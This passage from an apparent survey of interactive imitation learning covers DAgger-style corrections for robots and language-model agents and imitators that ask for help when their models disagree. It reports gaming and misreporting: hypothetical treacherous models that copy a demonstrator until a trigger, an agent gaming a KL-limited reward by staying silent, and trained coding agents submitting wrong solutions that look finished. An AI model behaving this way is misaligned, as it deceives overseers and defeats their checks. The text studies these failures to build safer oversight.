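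| AutoIntervene corrections | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Across all seven tasks, the automatic method succeeded in 140 of 175 trials and human gating in 120, though human gating did slightly better on two tasks. Tang and Zhi attribute the overall difference to operators keeping control for too long, which fills the data with things the policy can already do. The times include only the seconds in which the operator had control, and not the time spent watching, which is mainly what robot gating is meant to reduce.

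In a separate test, the researchers moved a box by 5 centimetres so that the robot's grasp would fail. AutoIntervene called the operator in all ten of these runs and in none of ten normal ones. Two versions of an earlier method, RND-DAgger, caught the failure in eight of ten runs but interrupted nine of ten normal ones. Calls counted as correct even if they came up to 3 seconds after the failed grasp, so AutoIntervene's perfect score doesn't show that it called for help before the error.

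*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general model that estimates from video how much of a task the robot has completed. The robot asks for help if this estimate drops sharply or stalls. Because the estimate doesn't depend on the policy's internal workings, the researchers could use one setting for every task and keep it as the policy learned. Most other monitors need recalibration after each update.

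They tested it on four simulated and four real tasks. On the real tasks, which included stacking blocks and taking bread from a toaster, average success rose from 49% to 64% after two rounds. Diff-DAgger, which requests help when the policy's output looks uncertain, reached 55%, and ThriftyDAgger reached 52.5%. The lead is small, at 51 successes in 80 trials (20 per task) against 44 and 42.

To account for human effort, the researchers divided the success rate of the robot and human together by 1 + h, where h is the share of runs in which the human took over. A team that always succeeds but needs the human in half its runs scores 1/1.5, or 0.67. In the last round, Reward-DAgger averaged 0.66 on the real-robot tasks, Diff-DAgger 0.59 and ThriftyDAgger 0.51. On these tasks, a run also counted as a success if a person judged that an expert could still have rescued it when the alarm sounded.

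In failed runs on two simulated tasks that the researchers had not used to choose the setting, the alarm came after an average of 35% and 41% of the time limit. A robot may keep missing its grasp for several seconds before the system detects a stall. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their method reacts to failures instead of anticipating them, which limits its use where the stakes are high or recovery is difficult.

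### What a falling intervention rate means

As a policy improves, people usually need to take over less often. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used human-gated corrections to train a two-armed robot to fold clothes, and they suggest using the intervention rate to decide whether to collect more data. The rate is a reasonable guide to when further corrections will teach the policy little, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot is safe.

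The intervention rate depends on how often the robot needs help and how often someone notices. Suppose a robot needs a takeover in 10 of every 1,000 runs and its supervisor notices 9 of them. Months later, the robot is no better, but the supervisor trusts it more and notices only 3. The intervention rate has fallen by two thirds, but missed failures have risen from 1 to 7. A robot-gated system can show the same pattern if its threshold for requesting help has risen. To tell whether the robot has improved, engineers have to count the failures in runs where nobody took over, for example by reviewing a random sample.

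A falling rate can also mean that the robot keeps meeting the same conditions. If it folds the same twenty shirts every week, it will soon need little help with them, but that doesn't show it can fold a raincoat. Su and colleagues collected data for one garment after another and found that later garments needed less, which they attribute to skills carrying over. But the robot didn't fold all the garments that needed little data equally reliably. They used 3.7 hours of data for trousers and 3.0 for towels, and in the final tests the robot folded towels successfully in all 20 trials but trousers in only 15.

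The takeover rate is least informative about a policy that imitates the demonstrator until some condition c occurs. Nobody has a reason to take over before c, so the policy could run for years without a takeover.

### Expert corrections for language-model agents

Language-model agents also drift away from their demonstrations. An agent that fixes software bugs may take dozens of turns reading files, editing code and running tests, and everything it has done so far becomes part of the input to its next decision. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) compared such agents with the stronger model they had learned to imitate. The gap between their histories grew sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30 and kept growing after that.

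The demonstrator here is another model, which can label thousands of runs without fatigue, but basic DAgger is still awkward. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a post by Lauffer for Scale AI, gives two reasons. First, a single corrected action doesn't show whether the bug would have been fixed, so the software's tests can't be used to check it. Second, asking the expert at every turn means repeatedly processing a long history from scratch.

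In Scale's method, the student model starts the task and the expert takes over at a random turn, up to turn 30. The expert receives the student's history as if it were its own and finishes the task. The researchers discard runs that fail the tests and train the student only on the expert's turns.

The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 31.2% at the start. Training on 3,000 full expert runs raised this to 36.0%, while 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs raised it to 39.0%. Adding more full runs brought it to 40.0%. Later handovers seemed slightly better for training. Handovers in the first 6 turns gave 31.0% and those after turn 15 gave 32.6%, a difference of only eight problems.

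The gain depended on what the researchers left out of the training data. When they also trained the 32-billion-parameter student on its own part of each run, it solved only 31.8%, which wiped out nearly all the gain. Passing the tests was also not enough to show that a run was worth copying, because in some passing runs the agent had read the same files over and over. Fewer than 4% of the runs had this kind of fault, but keeping them in the training data cut the result from 40.0% to 36.4%.

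Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, their method randomly picks the student or the teacher to act, and it picks the teacher less often as training goes on. The teacher gives its own answer at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student trains on those answers. The teacher's early help keeps a weak student from wasting whole runs in positions it can't recover from.

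The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters and the teacher had 30 billion. On 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the smaller student solved 27.3% and the larger one 29.8%. This was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best competing method, on-policy distillation, in which the student does the whole run and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to its words. A version in which the teacher took over once and finished the run, much like Scale's, did worse than mixing turn by turn but still beat on-policy distillation by about one point.

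In the same experiment, training changed how the smaller student fails. Subtracting the percentage of problems solved from the percentage submitted gives the percentage for which the agent handed in a wrong solution as finished.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter student | Solved | Wrong solution submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 40.9% | 47.9% |
| Full teacher runs | 22.9% | 74.7% | 2.4% |
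| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 75.1% | 1.5% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 70.6% | 2.1% |

Learning from an expert made the student more capable but made its failures harder to see. Before training, nearly half of its attempts ended without a solution, which any user would notice. After training, almost every failure was a wrong solution that looked finished. DAgger produced fewer of these than the other training methods, but still far more than the untrained student did.

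In both projects, the agents worked on isolated copies of software before deployment, where a bad edit harmed no one. The results support DAgger as a way to train agents, but neither project tested whether an expert could step in before a deployed agent deleted a customer's files.

### From one correction to a fleet

When a driver takes over from an imitation-trained car, the correction protects that car immediately, but every other car with the same policy keeps the fault until engineers find the recording, retrain and test the policy, and release the update.

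The delay matters because a fleet drives so far. Suppose a fault appears once every million kilometres, the fleet drives 5 million kilometres a day, and an update takes 60 days. The fault will appear about 300 times between the first correction and the update. If drivers take over in time in 95% of cases, they will be too late about 15 times. Continual learning detects the fault on the first day, but the fleet relies on drivers to prevent harm until the update arrives two months later.

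If the fault were a thousand times rarer, the fleet would encounter it about once every 200 days. There would be little time pressure, but there would be very few examples to learn from and a 5% chance that the first one was an accident.

Takeovers are also ambiguous. A driver may take the wheel because the car is about to hit something, because it is in the wrong lane for the next exit, or because the driver dislikes how it brakes. If engineers treat all of these as errors, the few that matter will be hard to find. Drivers also won't correct a car that fails to detect a cyclist if they haven't seen the cyclist themselves.

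### The limits of human demonstrators

A person needs time to see a problem, understand it and act. If that takes a second and a half, a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 45 metres before the person acts. Even a good driver who takes over can't prevent a collision that becomes likely only 40 metres ahead.

Supervisors find it harder to stay attentive as the imitator improves, because they have less to do. With robot gating, the robot decides when to ask for help, so the person doesn't have to watch constantly. But when called away from other work, they have to work out what led to the situation. A robot arm can usually hold still while they do this, but a car on a motorway has to keep moving.

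People are also inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that human demonstrators act partly from memory, so they may respond differently to the same state. For an imitator that sees only the current state, such labels contradict each other. The demonstrator may also know things that the imitator can't observe, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. If a driver pulls over because of a siren and the car has no microphone, the correction teaches the car to pull over in response to whatever else was in view.

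The hardest case is a state so unfamiliar that the demonstrator doesn't know the right action either. An expert driver, for example, has rarely practised recovering from the positions a bad imitator gets into. The experiments mostly avoid this problem. Zhao and colleagues assumed that their simulated expert could finish the task from any state in which it took over. For their simulations, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık chose tasks on which their expert consistently recovered from common failures.

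Scale's experiment gives some idea of what happens without that assumption. For its larger student, it used problems that the expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had already solved at least once from the beginning. When the expert took over from the student partway through, only 62% of the runs succeeded. Some of the failures may be bad luck, since the expert would not solve every problem again even if it started over. On a further, harder set of problems, 12% of the runs succeeded.

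Scale's method, TimelyDAgger and AutoIntervene train only on corrections from runs that ended well. This keeps bad corrections out of the data, but it also removes the runs that nobody could rescue. To teach the imitator to avoid unrecoverable states, the demonstrator has to step in earlier, while a good action is still available.

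## An imitator that asks when its models disagree

An imitator can avoid an unrecoverable state by asking for help beforehand, but it needs some sign that help is necessary. A policy that imitates until a chosen moment may show none of the signs that robot monitors check for. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) instead keeps many models of the demonstrator and compares the probabilities they assign to the next action. The more these probabilities differ among the plausible models, the more likely the imitator is to ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

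### How the imitator chooses

A model here is a rule that gives a probability to every action after any history. The engineers start with a list of models, which may be infinite as long as the models can be numbered. The list could contain every program that computes such probabilities within a set time limit. Each model π gets a positive prior weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1. For programs, the weight can halve with each extra bit of code.

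Each time the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator multiplies every model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Let w_t(π) be a model's weight before step t, starting from its prior weight. If the demonstrator then chooses action a_t after the history h_t, the new weight is

$$w_{t+1}(\pi)=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,w_t(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi'}\pi'(a_t\mid h_t)\,w_t(\pi')},$$

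where the sum runs over all the models. The imitator's own choices leave the weights unchanged. This avoids the mistake of the agent with five levers, which took its own first pull as evidence of what the demonstrator knew.

The imitator then ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. The model ranked n belongs to it if

$$w_t(\pi_n)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\big[\,w_t(\pi_1)+\dots+w_t(\pi_n)\,\big].$$

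The engineers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, the second-ranked model stays in if it has at least a tenth of the combined weight of the top two. A smaller α keeps more models.

Finally, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any top model gives it:

$$p_t(a)=\min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{top set}}\pi(a\mid h_t),\qquad \theta_t = 1-\sum_a p_t(a).$$

These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The shortfall, θ_t, is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose an action and then carries it out.

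The rule separates ignorance about the demonstrator from randomness in the demonstrator. If every top model assigns probability ½ to a driver turning left, the lowest probabilities for turning left and not turning left are both ½, so the imitator picks at random and doesn't ask the demonstrator. A monitor that measured the spread of the imitator's actions would have rated it as maximally uncertain.

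### A case with two models

Suppose a car keeps coming to the same junction, where the driver either goes or waits. The imitator has two models of the driver, each with a prior weight of 0.5, and α is 0.1, so both are in the top set.

| | Go | Wait | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the imitator asks and the driver goes, A's weight rises to 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. If the driver waits, A's weight falls to 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. Each "go" multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.5, so after six in a row B's weight is about 8%. B then drops out of the top set, and the imitator follows A without asking again.

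Removing B could be a mistake. If B is the right model, there is still a 4.7% chance of six "go" answers in a row, and the imitator would then go too often. With α at 0.001, removing B would take 18 such answers in a row, which makes the mistake much rarer but requires more questions.

The car, controlled by the imitator and driver together, doesn't behave exactly like the driver alone, even when both models are in the top set. If A is right, the driver waits 10% of the time. The car waits with probability 0.1 by the imitator's choice and 0.3 × 0.1 through the driver's answers, for a total of 0.13. This makes waiting 1.3 times as likely, which is a factor of 1 + θ. As long as the right model is in the top set, no action's probability can increase by more than this factor.

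### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume realizability, so the demonstrator's true policy π* must be among the models. Write w for its prior weight, |A| for the number of possible actions, and

$$s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The number s limits how much the imitator asks over its whole life:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\right]\le s.$$

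For this sum to stay finite, θ must on the whole shrink towards zero. The expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3), so the total may grow without limit, but questions take up a shrinking share of the steps. The sum uses the cube of θ because the imitator learns only when it asks. In ordinary Bayesian prediction, where the learner sees every outcome, the squared disagreement among the top models has a finite sum. This imitator asks with probability θ, which adds a third factor.

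An imitator that soon stopped asking would be worthless if it had settled on the wrong models. The chance that the true model stays in the top set at every step is therefore just as important:

$$\Pr\big(\pi^*\text{ is always in the top set}\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues track the inverse of the true model's weight. It starts at 1/w and doesn't rise on average, because the demonstrator's answers come from the true model. Since it is also always positive, its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/w. At the junction, the chance of losing the right model is therefore at most 20%, or 0.2% with α at 0.001.

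While the true model is in the top set, each p_t(a) is at most the demonstrator's probability for that action, so the gaps between the two add up to exactly θ_t. As θ_t shrinks, the imitator converges to the demonstrator. Given that the true model always stays in the set, the expected sum of the cubed gaps is at most s/(1 − α/w).

It is not enough for errors to become small in the long run, since one early error could change everything that follows. A further theorem therefore bounds the KL divergence between the histories the imitator produces and those the demonstrator would have produced. This divergence is the average, over the imitator's histories, of the logarithm of how much more probable each history is under the imitator than under the demonstrator. Over t steps it grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the divergence per step goes to zero. Measuring it in this direction favours safety,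 because it would be infinite if the imitator could bring about something the demonstrator never would, and a finite bound rules that out.

The last theorem concerns bad events. Let p be the probability that an event B happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. With the imitator in charge, the probability that B happens while the true model stays in the top set is at most

$$\frac{t^{2}s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^{2}s}{27\,p}-3\log\log\!\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}.$$

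Adding α/w covers the case where the true model drops out. The bound falls to zero as p does, but very slowly, roughly like 1/(log 1/p)³. This is because each step can make a history at most 1 + θ times as probable as under the demonstrator, and these factors multiply. If θ were 1% at each of 100 steps, any history would be at most 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times as probable. But the theorem on questions limits θ only on average over all runs, so the proof has to allow for the bad event happening only in the rare runs where the imitator asks far more than usual.

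If p is exactly zero, multiplying it by any of these factors still gives zero. So an imitator that keeps the true model in its top set never does anything the demonstrator had zero probability of doing.

### Safe only by comparison, with no second chances

All of these guarantees compare the imitator with the demonstrator, so faithfully copying the demonstrator's bad habits counts as success. In a situation nobody has met before, they make the imitator unlikely to do anything the demonstrator would have been very unlikely to do, but they don't cover whether the demonstrator would have coped.

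In return, the guarantee bounds the probabilities of events, so it doesn't need a limit on how bad an action can be, unlike the bounds for behavioural cloning and DAgger. Cohen and colleagues argue that people already keep devastating events very unlikely, and that raising the chance of such an event from one in a billion to 1% is much worse than raising it from 1% to 2%. An imitator that keeps the demonstrator's unlikely events unlikely preserves that caution without anyone having to list the events or rate how bad they are.

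The comparison of whole histories also requires what the paper calls fairness, meaning that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. A car that stops in traffic while it waits for an answer breaks this condition, and so does a supervisor who grows careless after a long spell without questions.

Earlier theory, including DAgger's, assumes that the learner can restart the task repeatedly. The paper compares a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. Some tasks don't allow restarts even in simulation. A sales representative who offends a client by email can't restart the relationship, and no simulator could anticipate what every client needs.

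A learner that relies on trial and error needs somewhere to make its mistakes. This imitator doesn't need restarts because it learns by asking questions, and an answer from any situation lowers the weight of wrong models. The models take the whole history as input, so the imitator never has to see the same state twice.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show why an agent needs some outside help. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. An agent that can learn only by acting may therefore get stuck with low reward on its first step. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in a world with infinitely many states and no resets, an agent that can ask a mentor eventually does nearly as well per step as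 the mentor, while asking less and less often.

Their agent recognises unfamiliar situations by their distance from earlier ones, and the method assumes that nearby states call for similar behaviour. This replaces the list of complete demonstrator models, but the number of steps needed rises steeply with n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per step shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. With ten dimensions, the agent would need 10^22 times as many steps to make that limit ten times smaller.

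### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator in a small simulation. The demonstrator works for an expensive travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the demonstrator answers four yes-or-no questions: whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. Clients like variety, so each answer is "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. The demonstrator knows these probabilities by intuition and couldn't write them down.

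Twelve probabilities with three possible values each make 3^12, or 531,441, models of the demonstrator. The researchers set α to 10^−14 and ran the simulation for 2^15, or 32,768, steps.

A client notices bad service and leaves for good when some other set of four probabilities explains the past recommendations more than 100 times better than the right set does. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after the first restaurant without one.

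Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator asked 486.75 questions on average, give or take 52.63, and no client ever left. Those questions came on 1.5% of the steps, but on most steps no client wants anything and all the models agree on doing nothing. A client needs a recommendation on about 3/8 of the steps (12,288), and the imitator asked about roughly 4% of those.

One run at step 1,000 shows how cautious the rule is. By then the demonstrator had answered 44 questions about the second client. The model with nearly all the weight gave a probability of 0.222 to recommending a starred, photogenic restaurant with no special vegetarian choice or local dishes. A rival model, which differed only in how often this client wants local specialities, gave it 0.111. The rival's weight was about one in four million, which was still far above the threshold, so the imitator used 0.111. The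 lowest probabilities for all sixteen possible recommendations add up to 0.37, so the imitator would still have asked about this client 63% of the time.

The rule also explains why the client who insists on Michelin stars stayed. The true model assigns zero probability to restaurants without a star, so the imitator can't choose one by itself as long as that model is in the top set. With equal prior weights, the chance that the true model ever drops out of the set is at most 10^−14 × 531,441, or about five in a billion. This bound is much stronger evidence than 20 runs without a failure.

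The theorem's bound on questions is very loose here. There are 17 possible actions, counting "do nothing", so with equal prior weights, s is about 2 × 10^50. An imitator that asked at every step would reach a sum of only 32,768, well within the bound. The bound on bad events is just as loose unless the demonstrator's probability is zero or so small that writing it out would take more than 10^19 decimal places. The imitator in the example therefore does far better than the proof guarantees, but the example is also an easy case, because every model has the same simple form and the true one is certain to be among them.

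### One honest model can block an act

Suppose the car has two models of its driver that have agreed on every action so far. One is correct. The other is treacherous, and from some moment c onwards it predicts that the driver will pull out in front of a lorry. The treacherous model happens to have simpler code, so its weight is 0.999 and the correct model's is 0.001. Let α be 0.0001, so both are in the top set.

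Until c, the models give the same probabilities, so neither causes the imitator to ask. At c, the correct model gives waiting a probability of 1 and pulling out 0, while the treacherous model gives the reverse. Each action therefore gets a probability of 0 from one of the models, so the imitator is certain to ask. The driver waits, and because the treacherous model gave waiting a probability of 0, its weight falls to 0 and it can't affect later choices.

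Nobody had to know what c was or produce it in a test. The view from the car could have been familiar, and nothing had gone wrong yet. An imitator that averaged its models by weight would have pulled out with a probability of 99.9%, and one that followed its best model would certainly have pulled out. This imitator uses the lowest probability that any of its top models gives to an act, so a single honest model among them is enough to prevent the act, however much weight the others have.

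The same rule handles wrong cues. A model that uses the cup's position to predict where to reach and a model that uses the bowl's position agree in every recording, so both keep their weight. When someone moves the bowl, the models predict different movements, so the robot asks before it reaches for the wrong place, and one answer is enough to remove the wrong model.

An ordinary ensemble of trained networks offers no such assurance, because all of its members may have learned to rely on the bowl. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the true model is on the list and that α is small enough to keep it in the top set. If α were 0.01 in the lorry example, the correct model's weight would be too small to stay in the top set, so the imitator would consult only the treacherous model and pull out without asking.

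In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen described what a treacherous model could still do while an honest one remained in the top set. It could change its probabilities slightly, which would lead to a few extra questions and make an action the demonstrator might take anyway slightly more likely, as with the car that waits 13% of the time instead of 10%. Otherwise it could only keep imitating in case the operators got tired of questions and raised α. Cohen also noted that interrupting a treacherous model with n times the weight of the true one still takes only one query rather than n. The total number of queries therefore depends on how many treacherous models there are and whether they deviate from the demonstrator at different times.

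*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the idea to judging another agent's actions. Its top set contains theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. If the true theory is in the set, the highest of these probabilities is at least as high as the true one. Blocking an action when the highest estimate is too large is the same kind of caution as the imitator's use of the lowest probability for each action.

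### Stopping instead of asking

A demonstrator isn't always available. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an imitator that learns only from recordings and stops when the recordings no longer determine what to do. It has two kinds of recordings. The first shows states and actions in the training environment, such as drives in one city with every steering command recorded. The second shows an expert acting in a new environment but doesn't include the actions, such as dashcam footage from another city.

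For a deterministic expert, the method picks any policy that fits all the training recordings, then picks a small group of other policies that also fit them, called validators. The imitator acts as long as all the validators agree with the chosen policy, and stops at the first disagreement. A robot that had learned to rely on the bowl could therefore stop in a kitchen where the bowl had moved, if at least one validator relied on the cup instead.

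The validators must be few, or the imitator would stop constantly, but at least one must disagree with the chosen policy before that policy departs from the expert. Nobody knows which rival policy is the expert's. Suppose we draw the expert's policy and K validators at random from the same pool. Each of these K + 1 policies is then equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen one, so the probability that the expert's policy disagrees before every validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). With nine validators, that is at most 10%. Goel and colleagues use this argument to develop a single way of drawing validators that works about equally well whichever policy is the expert's. The dashcam footage shows where the disagreements would occur.

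With n recordings of each kind, the chance of stopping in the training environment and the extra penalty before stopping in the new one both shrink roughly like √(log|Π|/n), where Π is the set of candidate policies. The extra penalty is also proportional to the largest total penalty a run can have, but it doesn't depend separately on the length of the task, which is also true of the best results for behavioural cloning. When the expert acts partly at random, a single disagreement means little, so the imitator adds up small differences and stops when the total passes a threshold.

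The researchers tried this on a simulated moon lander. The imitator learned from 30 landings without wind, plus 30 recordings of crosswind landings that left out the actions. The researchers used three validators, chosen by a shortcut because the full method would take too much computation. Over 20 trials, with a suitable threshold, the imitator almost never handed over to the expert in still air but often did in the wind. Raising the threshold made it hand over less often, and its performance in the wind worsened towards that of plain cloning.

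Selective imitation has advantages over asking. It needs no live demonstrator, and one version still works when no candidate policy matches the expert exactly. If the closest candidate departs from the expert in a fraction Δ of runs, the guarantees worsen by about √Δ. That could still be a lot, since √Δ is 10% when Δ is 1%.

This method offers less protection than the asking imitator against a rare, disastrous departure. Its guarantee limits the average extra cost, so a trigger that occurs once in a million runs barely affects it unless the cost is enormous. If the trigger never appears in the dashcam footage, nothing ensures that the method chooses a validator that would flag it. The asking imitator asks whenever any model in its top set disagrees, even one that has never differed from the others before.

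The imitator also learns nothing from stopping, so it will stop at the same place next time, and there is no general limit on how often it stops in the new environment. Stopping has to be safe, too. Goel and colleagues describe a car that pulls over in a blizzard, which is fine if there is somewhere to pull over. They also analyse a version that hands control to the expert for the rest of the run. The guarantee for this version covers performance over the whole run, including the effects of any bad position the imitator leaves the expert in.

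### Using an imitator to restrain another agent

Engineers also use imitators to restrain agents that learn from reward, by requiring the agent's KL divergence from the imitator to stay small. Developers have trained ChatGPT and other language models with a penalty on this divergence. If the agent always takes a course of action to which the imitator assigns probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows behaviour to which the imitator assigns a probability of about one in 22,000.

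In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen and colleagues prove that this restraint can fail when the imitator is an ordinary Bayesian learner, which averages its models instead of asking when they disagree. If a variant of one model needs 20 extra bits of code to switch policy after some unprecedented event, it keeps about a millionth of the original model's weight. Once the event has happened, the agent can adopt the variant's policy for a penalty of ln(2^20), or about 14 nats.

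The agent incurs this penalty only once. The imitator treats the agent's actions as more evidence about the demonstrator, so it soon assigns high probability to the new policy continuing, and following that policy adds almost nothing to the penalty. The total is about 14 nats however long the policy lasts. A very short program can describe a policy that gets nearly the highest possible reward, because it only has to search for the actions with the most reward. The theorem therefore implies that such a policy can stay within a modest limit on the total penalty, even if the demonstrator would never have acted that way. More demonstrations do little to rule it out.

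The researchers looked for the same effect in a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral-8x7B. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, as measured by an automatic score. An untrained copy of Mixtral served as the imitator, and the agent could depart from it by 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

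With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned the agent half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its allowance in the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral as teacher 88.7% of the time over the 20-nat agent and 84.7% of the time over the 10-nat agent.

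It is hard to believe that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after a student wrote "I didn't want to bother you." So although the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator, it was probably further than that from the people the imitator had learned from. Longer conversations with the same total allowance had at least as large a share of empty replies, so a small average divergence per word isn't reassuring. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, though. The theorem is worrying because a behavior can be simple because it earns a lot of reward, whereas silence was simple for some other reason.

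The 2024 paper proposes replacing the averaging imitator with one that uses the lowest probability its top models give each action and can ask for help. While the true model is in the top set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Staying within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore at least as strict as staying within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, so any policy that might take it exceeds every finite limit on divergence. In the example with 20 bits of code, the new policy's divergence from the imitator rises from 14 nats to infinity as soon as the policy includes such an action.

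Sometimes no action fits within the allowance, so the agent has to ask the demonstrator or do nothing. Staying within the allowance also limits how far the agent can improve on people, because it rules out some harmless but unfamiliar strategies.

Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the imitator, because nobody has a practical way to compute it for a rich set of models. They suggest that an ensemble of networks might be a step towards a practical method. But they are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

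## How many questions the guarantee needs and when it applies

The imitator at the travel agency asked fewer than 500 questions, but all of its models were simple rules that stayed the same over time. None of them copied the demonstrator up to a certain moment and then acted differently.

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano described a case in which such models force an imitator to ask far more questions. The imitator has N models of a person, one of them correct, and faces N decisions on which a mistake could be catastrophic. On one of these decisions, all the wrong models recommend the same disastrous act. On each of the others, a single wrong model rules out the right act and the rest allow it. One model disagrees with all the others every time, and the imitator can't tell whether that model is the correct one, so it has to keep asking.

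If the N models start with equal weight, the correct one has a weight of 1/N, so the number of questions grows in proportion to the inverse of that weight. Michael Cohen replied that the answers would rule out some wrong models along the way, but agreed with the conclusion. The bound Cohen and colleagues proved, s, is even worse. It contains 1/α³ as well as 1/w, where w is the true model's weight, and α has to be smaller than w, so in effect s grows with the fourth power of 1/w. The limit on questions over t steps is s^(1/3) t^(2/3), which only drops below one question per step after s steps. With w at 1/1,000, α at 1/100,000 and two possible actions, s is about 5 × 10^19. A system that acts ten times a second would take about 150 billion years to reach that many steps.

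Cohen thought Christiano's case was a poor guide to most of the learning. In Cohen's view, the first paragraph a person writes would rule out at least half of the models that began with more weight than the true one, because they would have predicted different words. As long as each answer halves the number of rivals, the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the true model's initial weight. Twenty halvings are enough to eliminate about a million rivals, and the demonstrator can supply those answers before deployment. Christiano replied that this phase must end if there are any treacherous models, because a competent one would almost never make an ordinary mistake.

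### A count that depends on a ratio

Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that needs fewer questions. It assumes two possible actions, 0 and 1, and models that each predict one of them with certainty. The true model has a prior weight of at least δ, and the engineers discard every model below δ. Malign models, which include the treacherous ones, have a total weight of at most ε. At each step, let p₀ be the combined prior weight of the surviving models that predict 0, and p₁ that of the models that predict 1. The imitator then

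- chooses 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε or p₁ = 0;
- chooses 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε or p₀ = 0;
- asks the demonstrator otherwise.

If 0 leads by more than ε, it would still lead without the malign models. If no surviving model predicts 1, the true model must predict 0.

To count the questions, let M be the total weight of the surviving models. The imitator asks only when the two sides differ by at most ε, and the answer removes one side, so

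$$M_{\text{new}}\le\frac{M+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

After about log₂(1/ε) questions, M is at most 2ε. Since each surviving model weighs at least δ, no more than 2ε/δ of them are left. Every further question has at least one model on each side, so it removes at least one. The total is therefore of order

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

The table leaves out the constant factor and sets ε to 0.001.

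| Ratio ε/δ | Questions | Time at one question a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 17 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 1.9 years |
| 2^100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2.4 × 10^24 years |

A tiny weight for the true model is no longer a problem in itself. If the true model has a weight of one in a billion and the malign models have a combined weight of one in a million, the imitator needs about 1,020 questions instead of a billion.

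Christiano accepted this count for demonstrators who never act at random. If a demonstrator sometimes acts at random, a treacherous model could shift probabilities slightly instead of making one clear error. Christiano expected the second term to become (ε/δ)² in that case, which is a million questions when ε/δ is 1,000. Cohen was less sure that the argument would carry over, because a series of shrinking probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, can still have an infinite sum.

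Kosoy also assumed that following any set of models is safe if none of them is malign, but elsewhere in the discussion gave a reason to doubt this. Combining actions from different harmless models can be dangerous. For example, one driver might pass a parked van on the left and another on the right, but a car that starts to follow the first and then switches to the second could hit the van.

### Whether treacherous models are simpler

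Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. If weight halves with every extra bit, a treacherous model that is 100 bits shorter than the honest one gets 2^100 times its weight. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to write down, 100 bits is one part in ten billion of its length.

Cohen's best guess was that the honest model would be shorter. A treacherous model has to compute what the person would do, and also when and how to deviate from it. Deleting the part that computes the deviation should leave a shorter program that imitates honestly.

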